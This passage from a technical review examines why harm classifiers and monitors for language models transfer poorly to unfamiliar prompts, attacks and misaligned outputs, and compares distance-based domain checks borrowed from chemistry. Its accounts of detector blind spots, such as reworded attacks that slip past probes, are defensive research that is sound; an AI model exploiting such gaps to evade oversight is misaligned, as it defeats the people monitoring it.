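*False Sense of Security* applies all three designs to probes that classify prompts. The researchers used seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on the model's last-layer activations at the last token of each prompt. The data came from seven public collections of harmful prompts and four of harmless ones, with at most 500 prompts from each.

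The easy version of the test used a mix of one harmful and one harmless collection, with a fifth of the prompts kept for testing. Accuracy was above 98% throughout. In the hard version, the classifiers were trained on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, together with one of two collections of harmful questions, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They were then tested on HarmBench and AdvBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests. Recall ranged from 10.5% to 43.4% after training on BeaverTailsEval, and from 0.0% to 15.2% after training on ForbiddenQuestions. The largest Llama and Gemma models did worse than the smallest.

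A badly placed threshold probably doesn't explain these results. The probes falsely flagged 4.8% to 20.8% of prompts from Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, they flagged a larger share of the Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts.

Reading a different layer didn't help much either. On three of the models, recall on AdvBench ranged from 23.3% to 46.0% for probes at the first, middle and last layers. When the researchers asked these three models directly whether a prompt was safe, the answers were correct for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four collections. The models can evidently distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so the weakness lies in what the probes learned from their training examples.

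The study covers prompts rather than outputs, and its probes were trained on hundreds of positive examples. It is therefore only indirect evidence about a classifier trained on a dozen harmful outputs, though a probe trained on fewer examples is probably at least as likely to learn the wrong pattern.

### Counting words

The word-count classifier in the study was naive Bayes. It multiplies the odds of harm by a fixed factor for every word in the text, or in logarithms:

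$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid x)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_w n_w(x)\,\log\frac{P(w \mid \text{harmful})}{P(w \mid \text{harmless})}$$

Here $n_w(x)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in text $x$, and the probabilities on the right come from counts in the training data. If "kill" is ten times as common in harmful training prompts as in harmless ones, each occurrence multiplies the odds by ten, including the one in "How to kill a Python process".

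The researchers gave this classifier single words, pairs and triples of words. On familiar collections, its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. A probe's 99% accuracy on such data is therefore little evidence that it understands harm. But the comparison doesn't prove that the probe relies on vocabulary, because two classifiers can be right about the same cases for different reasons.

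XSTest provides better evidence that the probes rely on words. The collection includes harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as the one about the Python process, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions.

### Keeping the form and changing the meaning

To separate form from meaning, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of each prompt with harmless ones of the same grammatical shape. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and a harmless collection, then tested them on the rewrites. Accuracy fell from at least 98.6% on the original data to between 8% and 37% on the rewrites. Because all the rewrites are harmless, this means the probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of them as harmful.

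GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites to remove the phrasing of the original prompts. The table shows the false-alarm rates before and after paraphrasing for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless collection.

| Model | Source of the prompts | Rewrites flagged | Paraphrased rewrites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
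| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Phrasing clearly had a large effect on these probes. But some of the rewrites are odd sentences, because the instructions asked GPT-4o for replacements that sounded like the original words. The training data also contained few harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, which made the difference hard to learn. Adding such rewrites to the training negatives might fix part of the problem. The researchers paraphrased only the harmless rewrites, so the test does not show whether the probes would still flag a harmful request in new phrasing, which matters more to a developer worried about missed attacks.

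### Leaving out one collection at a time

A single unfamiliar collection may be unusually hard or easy, so Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested on many. He assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 public collections, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails and tool outputs, and ordinary text. After merging two similar collections, he trained 17 linear probes, each on all but one collection, and tested each probe on the collection left out of its training.

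Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with whole collections left out. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

Six of the 17 collections contain only harmful prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can label prompts from these 11 correctly just by recognising the collection. A classifier trained on the same activations identified the right collection for 89% of prompts. False alarms were also more common on unfamiliar data. The false alarm rate on Enron emails rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the training data included no other Enron emails.

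Results varied widely between collections. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, but only 42.8% of HarmBench. On a small Qwen model, it caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small collections more weight or removing the directions in activation space that identify a collection. They changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points.

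He also left out whole categories of attack. The category of plain harmful requests consists of AdvBench and HarmBench, whose prompts have similar activations. Average recall on the two was 71.1% when he left out one at a time and 44.6% when he left out both, so a held-out source is a much easier test when a similar source remains in the training data.

### Studies that find better transfer

Some classifiers do better. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes and more flexible ones on WildGuardMix, a collection of 86,800 harmful and harmless training prompts, many written as attacks. The probes used activations from layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B, averaged over all tokens. Recall was 99% to 100% on 200 HarmBench prompts, 79% to 83% on real chatbot conversations from ToxicChat, and 85% to 90% on a collection from OpenAI. The false-alarm rate on the OpenAI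 collection was 32% to 34%.

Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, studied outputs as well as prompts. They fine-tuned encoders, language models that read a whole text at once and return a label instead of writing a reply. For training they used 563,216 pairs of prompts and responses, which seven automated judges labelled by majority vote. They kept all responses to the same question in one part of the data so that an encoder couldn't succeed by remembering the question. The final test used two benchmarks absent from training, JailbreakBench and AILuminate, with 42,899 responses from four recent models, but two of those models had also produced responses for the training data.

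The smaller encoder (150 million parameters) had an AUROC of 0.939 and missed 42.2% of the harmful cases. The larger one (400 million) had an AUROC of 0.929 and missed 14.6%. These error rates are hard to interpret because the test labels describe the prompts, so a refusal of a harmful prompt would count as harmful. The published precision and recall also imply that only about 5% of the cases were labeled harmful, which seems low for two collections of safety tests. The study shows that an encoder can rank cases from new benchmarks well, but it doesn't show how many harmful outputs the encoder would miss.

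In the most recent of these experiments, *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) left out one collection at a time from a set of 13 and used newer models, including Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B. Their basic probes had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.99 on the nine collections with harmful prompts. They then appended a short instruction to the user's message, asking the model to classify it, and read the activations at the end of the instruction. This raised the average AUROC by up to about four points. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" or "B" worked nearly as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign".

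Part of their analysis suggests why some probes transfer poorly. For each collection, they computed a harmfulness direction from mean activations, much as Aziz and colleagues did. In Gemma 4, the directions from different collections were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.18. When they left one collection out of the computation, the resulting direction separated that collection's harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of only 0.74. Adding the instruction raised the cosine to 0.90 and the AUROC to about 0.93. In the Llama and Qwen models, the direction transferred well even without the instruction, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.96.

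### Why the results differ

HarmBench appears in four of these studies, and the results on it range from complete failure to near perfection.

| Study | Model | Training data | Result on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False Sense of Security* | Gemma 3 27B | two collections | recall 0.0% or 16.5% |
| *False Sense of Security* | Llama 3.1 8B | two collections | recall 7.5% or 29.0% |
| Fomin | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 collections | recall 42.8% |
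| David and Fomin | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 collections | AUROC 0.81; recall 24.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate |
| Oldfield and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | WildGuardMix | recall 99% to 100% |

Training data probably accounts for most of the difference. The cleanest comparison is on AdvBench with Llama 3.1 8B, where two of the studies read the last layer near the end of the prompt. Recall was 15.2% or 41.7% in *False Sense of Security*, depending on the training set, and 90.8% in Fomin's experiment. His probe also raised fewer false alarms on Dolly (0.4%, against 5.8% and 14.0%), so its higher recall didn't come simply from flagging more prompts. But its training data included HarmBench, and when he removed both HarmBench and AdvBench from training, recall on the pair fell below 50%. Varied training data seems to help mainly because it is more likely to include something that resembles the new source.

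Besides its size, WildGuardMix has the advantage that its harmful and harmless prompts come from the same collection, so a probe can't get the label right just by recognising the source.

The choice of layer and token position has less consistent effects. Fomin raised recall on HarmBench from 43% to 65% by reading the last token of the formatted prompt instead of the last token of the user's message. The same change cut recall on a collection of email attacks from 71% to 29%. Choosing the position that works best on one held-out source may therefore make the classifier worse on another.

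Some apparent failures are disagreements about what counts as harmful. Oldfield and colleagues attribute most of their false alarms to this. For example, their probes flagged "Show me some bikini wallpapers", which is labelled harmless in ToxicChat. Studies also use different sets of HarmBench prompts. Oldfield and colleagues left out requests for copyrighted text and requests that come with a supporting passage. Fomin used twice as many prompts and probably included both kinds, though it is odd to expect a harm detector to flag a request for copyrighted song lyrics.

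The same result can look like success or failure depending on the metric. In David and Fomin's basic version, the AUROC on HarmBench looked decent, at 0.81 to 0.89 for the three models, but recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was only 17% to 31%. Jeon and colleagues' two encoders had nearly the same AUROC, but one missed almost three times as many cases as the other at the thresholds chosen on familiar data.

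F1 scores are also hard to compare across test sets, because they depend on how common harm is in each one. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a small text classifier on one collection at a time. When trained on AEGIS2.0, the classifier had an F1 score of 87.5% on new prompts from that collection, 79.0% on WildGuardMix and 70.0% on ToxicChat. Some of that decline may be due to differences in how common harm is rather than to poor transfer. Only about 7% of the ToxicChat prompts that Oldfield and colleagues used are harmful, and their linear probe had an F1 score of 46% on that set, with a recall of 78.7% and a false-alarm rate of 12.5%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its F1 score would be 82% on a test set that was half harmful.

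### Leaving out one incident at a time

In the invented example, the developer can hold out each of the four incidents in turn, set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on the held-out harmless conversations, and count how many of the incident's three outputs the probe flags. Running naive Bayes in the same rounds takes seconds. Suppose the results look like this:

| Classifier and test | Incident A | Incident B | Incident C | Incident D |
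|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, one output left out | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Probe, whole incident left out | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Word counts, whole incident left out | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The second row shows that the probe detected incident D only when it had other outputs from D to learn from. The first row alone would make the classifier look perfect. The developer can read the three outputs to see what sets them apart, perhaps a different language or a much longer text. The developer should report every incident separately, because an average recall of 8 out of 12 would hide the failure on D.

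Word counts are enough to catch incident A, so A is weak evidence that the probe detects more than word choice. The probe does better on B and C, the two incidents where the classifiers differ, but if they were equally good, it would still do better on both with probability 1/4. The probability of it doing better on all four incidents would be 1/16, or 6.3%, so four incidents can't establish at the usual 5% level that a probe beats a word count. These figures are approximate because the training data overlaps between rounds.

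Four good rounds also cannot rule out a common type of attack that the classifier misses. A type that makes up a quarter of all incidents has a 32% chance of being absent from four independent incidents. The test is also easier than it looks if two of the four incidents come from the same attacker, because when one is held out, the training data still contains a closely related incident. The same problem arises with AdvBench and HarmBench, which are closely related.

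To learn more without new incidents, the developer can write two variants of each of the 12 outputs, a harmless twin with the same phrasing and a paraphrase that keeps the harm. A person should check them all, because a language model used to write them may remove the harm from a paraphrase or leave some in a twin. As with synthetic positives, the developer has to hold out all versions of an output together with its incident. If the probe flags most of the twins, it is responding to form, and the developer can then add the twins from incidents that are not held out to its training data as negatives. If it flags the originals but not the paraphrases, a reworded attack would get past it. A good result on both is encouraging, but it covers only the changes in wording that the developer thought of.

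Every held-out source likewise tests only for shifts that someone thought to collect. Fomin points out that leaving out one collection understates the problem when the collections share a method, and that it doesn't measure how well a classifier works against attackers who adapt to it. His 17 collections are all public sets of prompts, and no split of existing data will include a kind of harmful output that nobody has noticed yet. Distance checks, which compare each new input with the training data, are at least meant to detect such cases when they arrive.

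## Applicability-domain checks

An applicability-domain check compares each new input with the training data. It marks the input as inside or outside the region where the developer claims a given level of reliability for the model's predictions. The idea comes from chemistry, where regulators had to decide when to trust a QSAR model's prediction for a chemical.

### The OECD principles

Regulators have tens of thousands of chemicals to assess and cannot test them all in a laboratory. QSAR models can fill some of the gaps, but each works only for certain types of chemical, and agencies once differed widely in how they used the predictions. In March 2002, chemical industry associations held a workshop in Setubal, Portugal, that produced a first set of common principles. Experts at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tested these in 11 case studies and revised them,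 and the OECD adopted the revised principles in November 2004.

According to the OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007), five pieces of information should accompany a model:

1. a defined endpoint, which is the effect that the model predicts;
2. an unambiguous algorithm, so that other people can reproduce the predictions;
3. a defined domain of applicability;
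4. appropriate measures of how well the model fits its training data, how robust it is, and how well it predicts new cases;
5. an explanation of the mechanism, if possible.

The OECD principles set no minimum reliability for predictions, because the OECD leaves that decision to national authorities. For a safety classifier, the endpoint would be a written definition of harm together with the labelling rules.

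Over the following years, regulators found that even a valid model can make unacceptable predictions. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds four principles for judging individual predictions. The input must be correct, the substance must lie within the model's domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must suit the regulatory purpose. Assessors rate the uncertainty of each item on a checklist as low, medium or high. Undocumented items count as highly uncertain by default.

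### Similarity and reliability

The OECD defines the applicability domain as the region of chemical structures and responses in which "the model makes predictions with a given reliability". In practice, most methods measure only how similar a new case is to the training data, on the assumption that predictions for similar cases are reliable.

A simple example in the OECD's 2007 guidance shows why this is often reasonable. Suppose a chemist knows how strongly ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol act as narcotics, and fits a line that predicts the effect from molecular weight. Pentanol is a similar alcohol whose weight falls between those of butanol and hexanol, so it lies inside the domain. Methanol is lighter than all five and octanol is heavier, so predictions for them are extrapolations.

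But similar molecules can behave very differently. Acrolein, the smallest member of a family of aldehydes, is considerably more toxic than the pattern in the rest of the family suggests. Adding a halogen atom to a simple hydrocarbon chain leaves the mechanism of toxicity unchanged, but adding one at a particular position in an ester makes the molecule drastically more toxic because it can then undergo a different reaction. According to the guidance, a prediction inside the domain may therefore be unreliable.

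A prediction can also be reliable when the substance lies outside the model's domain. The substance may be outside only because nobody had tested anything like it when the chemists built the model. If newer data show that the model predicts similar substances well, the 2023 OECD framework allows assessors to trust the prediction more. The framework therefore treats domain and reliability as separate questions. To judge reliability, assessors look at how well the model predicted similar substances (preferably ones it was not trained on), whether the training data densely cover the region around the substance, and whether the prediction fits what chemists know about the mechanism.

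Under the framework, predictions of no effect warrant particular caution. Some models search a molecule for fragments that chemists associate with toxicity. If a model finds none, the molecule may be harmless, or it may contain a toxic fragment that the model was never trained to recognise. Similarly, an output that a safety classifier labels "harmless" may contain a kind of harm that the classifier was never trained to recognise.

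A narrower domain usually improves a model's measured performance inside it but leaves more cases without a usable prediction. A developer could report excellent recall by drawing the domain tightly around the known positives, so the recall figure means little without the share of inputs that fall outside the domain.

### How each method draws the boundary

Suppose the language model in the invented example has activation vectors with 4,096 entries, a common size for models with about 8 billion parameters. (The 2,560 entries assumed earlier would lead to the same conclusions.) The developer has $n = 512$ training outputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and wants to check a new output $x$.

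The simplest method uses descriptor ranges. The new case is inside if every feature $j$ lies between the smallest and largest training values:

$$\min_i x_{ij} \le x_j \le \max_i x_{ij}.$$

A range check is useful for a few meaningful features. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, so a limit on input length would be a sensible part of a probe's domain. With thousands of features, the check becomes too strict. If the 512 outputs were independent, a new output from the same source would fall within the range of any one feature with probability 511/513. If the features were also independent, it would fall within all ten ranges 96% of the time for ten features, but within all 4,096 ranges only once in about nine million cases. Activation entries are correlated, so the real figure would be less extreme.

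Ranges also ignore combinations of features. If all the long training texts are prose and all the short ones are computer code, the ranges still include a long text made up of code. The convex hull excludes it. This is the set of all weighted averages of the training cases,

$$x = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

The hull can still contain large empty regions, because it includes any gaps between the points. It is also useless in high dimensions. 512 points span at most 511 dimensions, so their hull has no volume in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a new vector would practically never lie inside it.

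Leverage comes from linear regression. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per training case and $p$ columns, including a column of ones for the intercept. The leverage of a new case is

$$h = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x.$$

If the linear model is correct and its errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the fitted value at $x$ is $\sigma^2 h$, where $h$ is the leverage. The training data therefore constrain the fitted value only weakly where leverage is high. The average leverage of the training cases is $p/n$, and chemists usually set the boundary at three times this average, $3p/n$. Leverage is calculated without the labels, so it doesn't depend on whether a case is positive or negative.

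The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the mean $\mu$ of the training data, relative to the spread of the data in each direction:

$$D^2 = (x - \mu)^\top S^{-1} (x - \mu),$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix. It ranks cases in the same order as leverage, since $h = 1/n + D^2/(n-1)$ when the model has an intercept. Both methods assume that the training data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. For data with several clusters, a developer can measure the distance to the mean of each class and keep the smallest.

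A nearest-neighbour check makes no assumption about the overall shape of the data. Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026), in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations*, computed the average distance $\bar{d}$ from a new compound to its three nearest training compounds. They then compared it with the same average for each training compound:

$$z = \frac{\bar{d} - \text{mean}(\bar{d}_j)}{\text{sd}(\bar{d}_j)}.$$

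The compound is outside the applicability domain if its $z$ is about 1.64 or higher. Under a normal distribution, which is only an approximation here, values that high occur no more than 5% of the time.

Density methods estimate how common cases like $x$ are, for instance by placing a small bump $K_b$ of width $b$ on every training case and averaging:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i K_b(x - x_i).$$

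Cases with a density below some cutoff are outside the applicability domain. These methods can represent separate clusters and the gaps between them, but the result depends on the width $b$, and the amount of data needed grows very quickly with the number of dimensions.

### Leverage and neighbours in the invented example

With 512 outputs and 4,096 dimensions, the developer cannot compute leverage because the matrix $X^\top X$ has more than 4,000 rows but a rank of at most 512, so it has no inverse. The usual remedy is to reduce the vectors to a few principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the training outputs vary most. With 10 components and an intercept, $p = 11$, and the cutoff is $33/512$, or about 0.064.

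This boundary is generous, because an output can lie more than five standard deviations from the centre along one component and still count as inside. If the components were normally distributed, only about one in 2,400 new outputs from the same source would fall outside.

The larger problem is that 500 of the 512 outputs are harmless. Suppose all 12 positives lie near 4 on one component and near 0 on the other nine, measured in standard deviations of the harmless outputs. The probe will rely mainly on that component. Now suppose a new kind of attack produces an output at 4 on a different component and 0 on the rest. Its leverage is about 0.034, roughly half the cutoff, so the check places it inside the domain. Yet it is farther from every known positive than from the average harmless output, and the probe scores it like an ordinary harmless output. Deleting all 12 positives would leave its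 leverage practically unchanged.

The principal components have a similar bias, since they mostly describe how harmless outputs differ from one another. A harmful output that differs from harmless ones only along a discarded direction looks ordinary.

Fitting the domain to the positives alone doesn't solve this. The means of four incidents span only three dimensions, so the spread in the other seven would reflect small differences between outputs of the same incident. Almost any output from a fifth incident would then look far away, and so would most harmless traffic.

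The nearest-neighbour check has a different problem with this dataset. Each harmless training output has four others from the same conversation, so its three nearest neighbours are probably all from that conversation. Suppose their average distance is 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across the training outputs. For an output from a new harmless conversation, the training set contains nothing from the same conversation. If its nearest neighbours are at a distance of 4, then $z = 4$ and the check marks it as outside, as it would for nearly every new conversation. The developer can correct this by ignoring neighbours from the same conversation or incident when computing the training distances.

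### Evidence from chemistry

Conformal guarantees depend on exchangeability, so a check that identified the cases where they fail would be valuable. Hosni and colleagues tested whether their nearest-neighbour check could do this. They described each compound by 1,024 yes-or-no structural features. The distance between two compounds was the share of their combined features that only one of them had.

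To predict measured values, they used conformal intervals meant to contain the true value at least 68% of the time. For yes-or-no properties they used Venn-ABERS prediction, which turns a classifier's score into a probability. It recalibrates the scores twice, once as if the new compound were inactive and once as if it were active. This gives a lower estimate $p_0$ and an upper estimate $p_1$ of the probability that the compound is active, which combine into

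$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}.$$

They applied the check to 45 public datasets and two from the agrochemical company Syngenta. The test compounds were either newer than the training compounds or from different structural clusters. The table shows how often the models did better inside the domain than outside. Each range runs from the least to the most favourable combination of performance measure and test set. The percentages are of datasets or, for Syngenta, of time periods.

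| Data | Test compounds outside | Predictions better inside | Uncertainty estimates better inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tox21, toxicity (12 datasets) | 2–4% | 25–100% | 67–100% |
| ChEMBL, active or inactive (12 datasets) | 57–96% | 67–83% | 25–92% |
| ChEMBL, measured activity (21 datasets) | 0–90% | 85–100% | 60–95% |
| Syngenta, persistence in soil | 15–39% | 0–75% | 75–100% |
| Syngenta, solubility in fat relative to water | 15–39% | 100% | 50–100% |

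Models usually performed better on compounds inside the applicability domain than on those outside it, but the evidence for many individual datasets was weak. No Tox21 result was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, probably because only 4 to 20 compounds per test set fell outside the domain. In the two classification groups, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive compounds) was better than chance in 76% of the results inside the domain and 46% of those outside.

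For the Syngenta solubility data, the conformal intervals' coverage inside the domain exceeded the 68% target in two of four time periods and came very close in a third. Outside the domain, it never reached the target. On the public data, average coverage inside the domain always fell short of 68%. The check can therefore restore part of a conformal guarantee, but it doesn't make the compounds inside the domain an exchangeable sample. The results may also look slightly better than they would on new data, because the researchers chose this check after comparing alternatives on 11 of the same public datasets.

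The share of compounds outside the domain depended strongly on the training data. Hosni and colleagues attribute the low share for Tox21 to its more diverse training compounds. In a diverse collection, even training compounds can be far from their nearest neighbours, so a new compound has to be very unusual to fall outside the domain. The 500 harmless outputs in the invented example would probably have the same effect, because they cover many kinds of ordinary conversation. A wide domain would then reflect the variety of harmless outputs rather than broad coverage of harm.

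*Rethinking the applicability domain analysis in QSAR models* (Mora, Marquez and colleagues, 2024) examined predictions that a domain check had wrongly marked as reliable. It reassessed five published models, three predicting androgen receptor binding or activity and two predicting membrane permeability, and used decision trees to find groups of compounds with many prediction errors. The wrongly trusted predictions were overwhelmingly in the groups with the highest error rates. A model can therefore fail often on some groups of compounds within its domain, even if its average performance is good.

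They recommend validating the domain method for each model and collecting new data where errors are concentrated. A chemist can do this with measured results for compounds throughout the domain. A developer with 12 positives and many negatives can look for clusters of false alarms, but has too few positives to map where the classifier misses harm.

### Out-of-distribution detection for text

Machine learning researchers usually call the same task out-of-distribution detection. Šléher, Brach and colleagues (*Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models*, 2025) tested it on systems that send questions about law, finance or health to a suitable language model and should reject everything else. They trained classifiers on about 9,600 questions from each field and took the unfamiliar texts from seven other collections: three of toxic or hateful English, one each of offensive Danish and Slovak,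 one of questions about machine learning, and one of general web questions.

| Method | Familiar questions routed correctly | Unfamiliar texts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with a prompt | 95.7% | 88.0% |
| Small network on word counts, threshold 0.99 | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| Small network on word counts, threshold 0.75 | 93.7% | 73.3% |
| Similarity of text embeddings | 90.0% | 42.5% |
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT, threshold 0.99 | 99.9% | 19.7% |

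The last row shows the risk of using a classifier's own confidence as a domain check. ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task, was almost perfect on familiar questions. But it assigned about 80% of the unfamiliar texts, including every question about machine learning, to law, finance or health with high confidence.

The similarity method, which compares vectors representing the meaning of texts, comes closest to a classical domain check. It rejected 96.7% of the general web questions but only 20% to 40% of the texts in each of the five abusive collections. A check can therefore detect most unfamiliar text that is harmless but miss most that is harmful, and an average over both would hide the difference.

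Guard models had the opposite pattern on some collections. Llama Guard 3 8B rejected 93.3% of one collection of English hate speech and almost none of the web questions, as a harm detector should. But it rejected only 5.2% of the Danish texts and 7.5% of the Slovak ones.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses out-of-distribution detection to help a guard model adapt to new attacks. The paper compares several detection methods on 1,050 unfamiliar and 954 familiar prompts, and Mahalanobis distance worked best. For each wave of unfamiliar prompts, the researchers then updated the guard on 50 examples and tested it on 50 others.

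Developers often set the threshold of a detector for unfamiliar inputs at a percentile of its scores on familiar ones. If they choose the 95th percentile, the detector flags 5% of familiar inputs by construction. For an operator with a million harmless conversations and 100 harmful ones, that would mean about 50,000 harmless conversations flagged. Even if the detector also flagged all 100 harmful ones, reviewers would have to read about 500 conversations for each harmful one they found.

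Combining a detector with a guard model may be better than using the detector alone. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports average recall on unfamiliar types of misaligned behaviour. One added detector uses Mahalanobis distance, and the other uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model.

| Monitor | Recall at 0.5% false alarms | Recall at 1% | Recall at 2% |
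|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 33.7% | 38.8% | 44.1% |
| Several guard models combined | 34.0% | 37.0% | 42.5% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 36.0% | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | 34.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
| Guard model and both detectors | 35.5% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

Combining several guard models helped little or not at all, so the detectors probably contribute information that guard models lack. But the benefit was small at the strictest limit, and at 2%, using both detectors was worse than Mahalanobis distance alone. Even the best result in the table leaves 43.7% of the unfamiliar failures undetected.

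*Trust The Typical* (2026) goes further and proposes training without harmful examples, by learning what safe text looks like and flagging whatever departs from it. This is attractive when harmful examples are scarce, because the developer needs them only for testing.

The paper also describes a geometric effect that simple distance checks don't account for. In high dimensions, typical cases lie far from the mean. If a vector has 1,024 independent entries, each with a standard deviation of 1, its distance from the mean is almost always close to $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. The paper reports a similar concentration of distances in 10,000 safe texts. A vector exactly at the mean would be very unusual, yet leverage and Mahalanobis distance would rate it as the most typical case.

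Some jailbreaks and similar attacks contain strange strings of characters, but others are fluent requests that differ from harmless ones by a few words. *Trust The Typical* therefore goes too far in claiming that such attacks are out of distribution by definition because they must deviate from natural language. Unfamiliar text can also be safe.

A developer should therefore test the domain check in the same rounds as the classifier. In the invented results where whole incidents were held out, the probe missed all three outputs from incident D. The developer can also fit the domain check without D, then count how many of these outputs and of the 300 held-out harmless conversations it marks as outside the domain. If it marks D's outputs and only a few harmless conversations, it may be worth running alongside the probe, although one incident is weak evidence. If it places D's outputs inside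 the domain, it would have missed the same attack as the probe.

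## Why open-ended inputs do not fit a bounded domain

A QSAR model receives only molecules, and a molecule's toxicity does not depend on who is asking about it. A safety classifier for a general-purpose assistant may receive anything that people can type or a language model can write. A developer can still compute distances and draw a boundary, but the fact that an input falls inside it is much weaker evidence that the classifier will be right.

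### Different embeddings give different domains

Text has no agreed, finite list of properties, so developers use an embedding, a function that turns a text into a vector. The embedding can be a text encoder or one layer of a language model. Distance checks compare these vectors, so changing the embedding changes which texts fall inside the domain. Chemists also choose among sets of descriptors, but every set describes the same atoms and bonds.

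In tests by Šléher and colleagues, rejection rates differed greatly between two query routers that used the same type of classifier, a support vector machine, on different embeddings. The router using BGE-small embeddings rejected 63.8% of the Slovak hate speech and 59.7% of the general web questions. The one using MiniLM embeddings rejected 34.6% of the hate speech and 81.9% of the web questions.

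In Ronchetti's audit of the nearest-neighbour guard, the activation score and the text encoder's score also disagreed, even though both measure closeness to the same 100 stored examples within each task. On one model's test set, the encoder had an AUROC of 0.811 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens with harmful content, and the activations had 0.587. On short texts in the other task, which was detecting unsupported answers, the activations reached at least 0.992 and the encoder stayed close to chance (0.513 to 0.523). A developer can find out which embedding suits a new harm only by testing on positive examples of it.

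### Twelve points in thousands of dimensions

The previous section noted that the convex hull of 512 training outputs has no volume in a space of 4,096 dimensions. For the 12 positives alone, the region is much smaller still. Every point in their hull has the form

$$x = x_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{12} c_i (x_i - x_1),$$

so the hull extends in at most 11 directions. If a new positive comes from a continuous distribution over the whole space, the probability that it falls in this region is zero. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the hull check useless once the dimensions outnumber the points.

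Collecting more data doesn't help much. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as making a prediction for a point inside the hull of the training data, and extrapolation as making one for a point outside it. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point lies inside the hull of $N$ others goes to one if $N$ is above

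$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and to zero if it is below. For 100 dimensions, the formula gives about $10^{13}$ points.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, using 512-entry activation vectors from an image-recognition network. With 10 randomly chosen entries, 95% of test images of handwritten digits lay inside the convex hull of 50,000 training images. The share fell to 52% with 20 entries and 14% with 30. Since trained networks still classify such images well, the researchers conclude that extrapolation in this sense does not indicate poor performance. A hull check on a probe's activations would mark practically every input as outside, including those the probe classifies correctly.

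Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes part of this in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He accepts the geometry but argues that a network's activations occupy a curved surface with few dimensions, and that one should measure the hull along that surface. To find the surface, he trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses vectors into a few numbers and reconstructs them. For digits and small photographs, four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the original network's accuracy, and most test images then lay inside the hull. Even so, hull membership had no obvious connection with accuracy, and distance to the training examples predicted errors better.

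His result makes distance checks look more promising than hull checks, but it comes from image collections with tens of thousands of training examples, and twelve positive examples are too few to learn the shape of such a surface.

Another option is to add a margin around the hull. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes such an enlarged hull for optimization problems in which part of the model comes from data. With 12 positives, the margin has to be very large. Suppose the 4,096 entries are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The distance from a new vector from the same distribution to the hull of the 12 then averages about 67, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Shifting the distribution by four standard deviations along one entry, which a linear probe could easily detect, increases the average distance by only about 0.1. A margin wide enough to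 include new positives would therefore include almost all the shifted vectors too.

### One word can change the label

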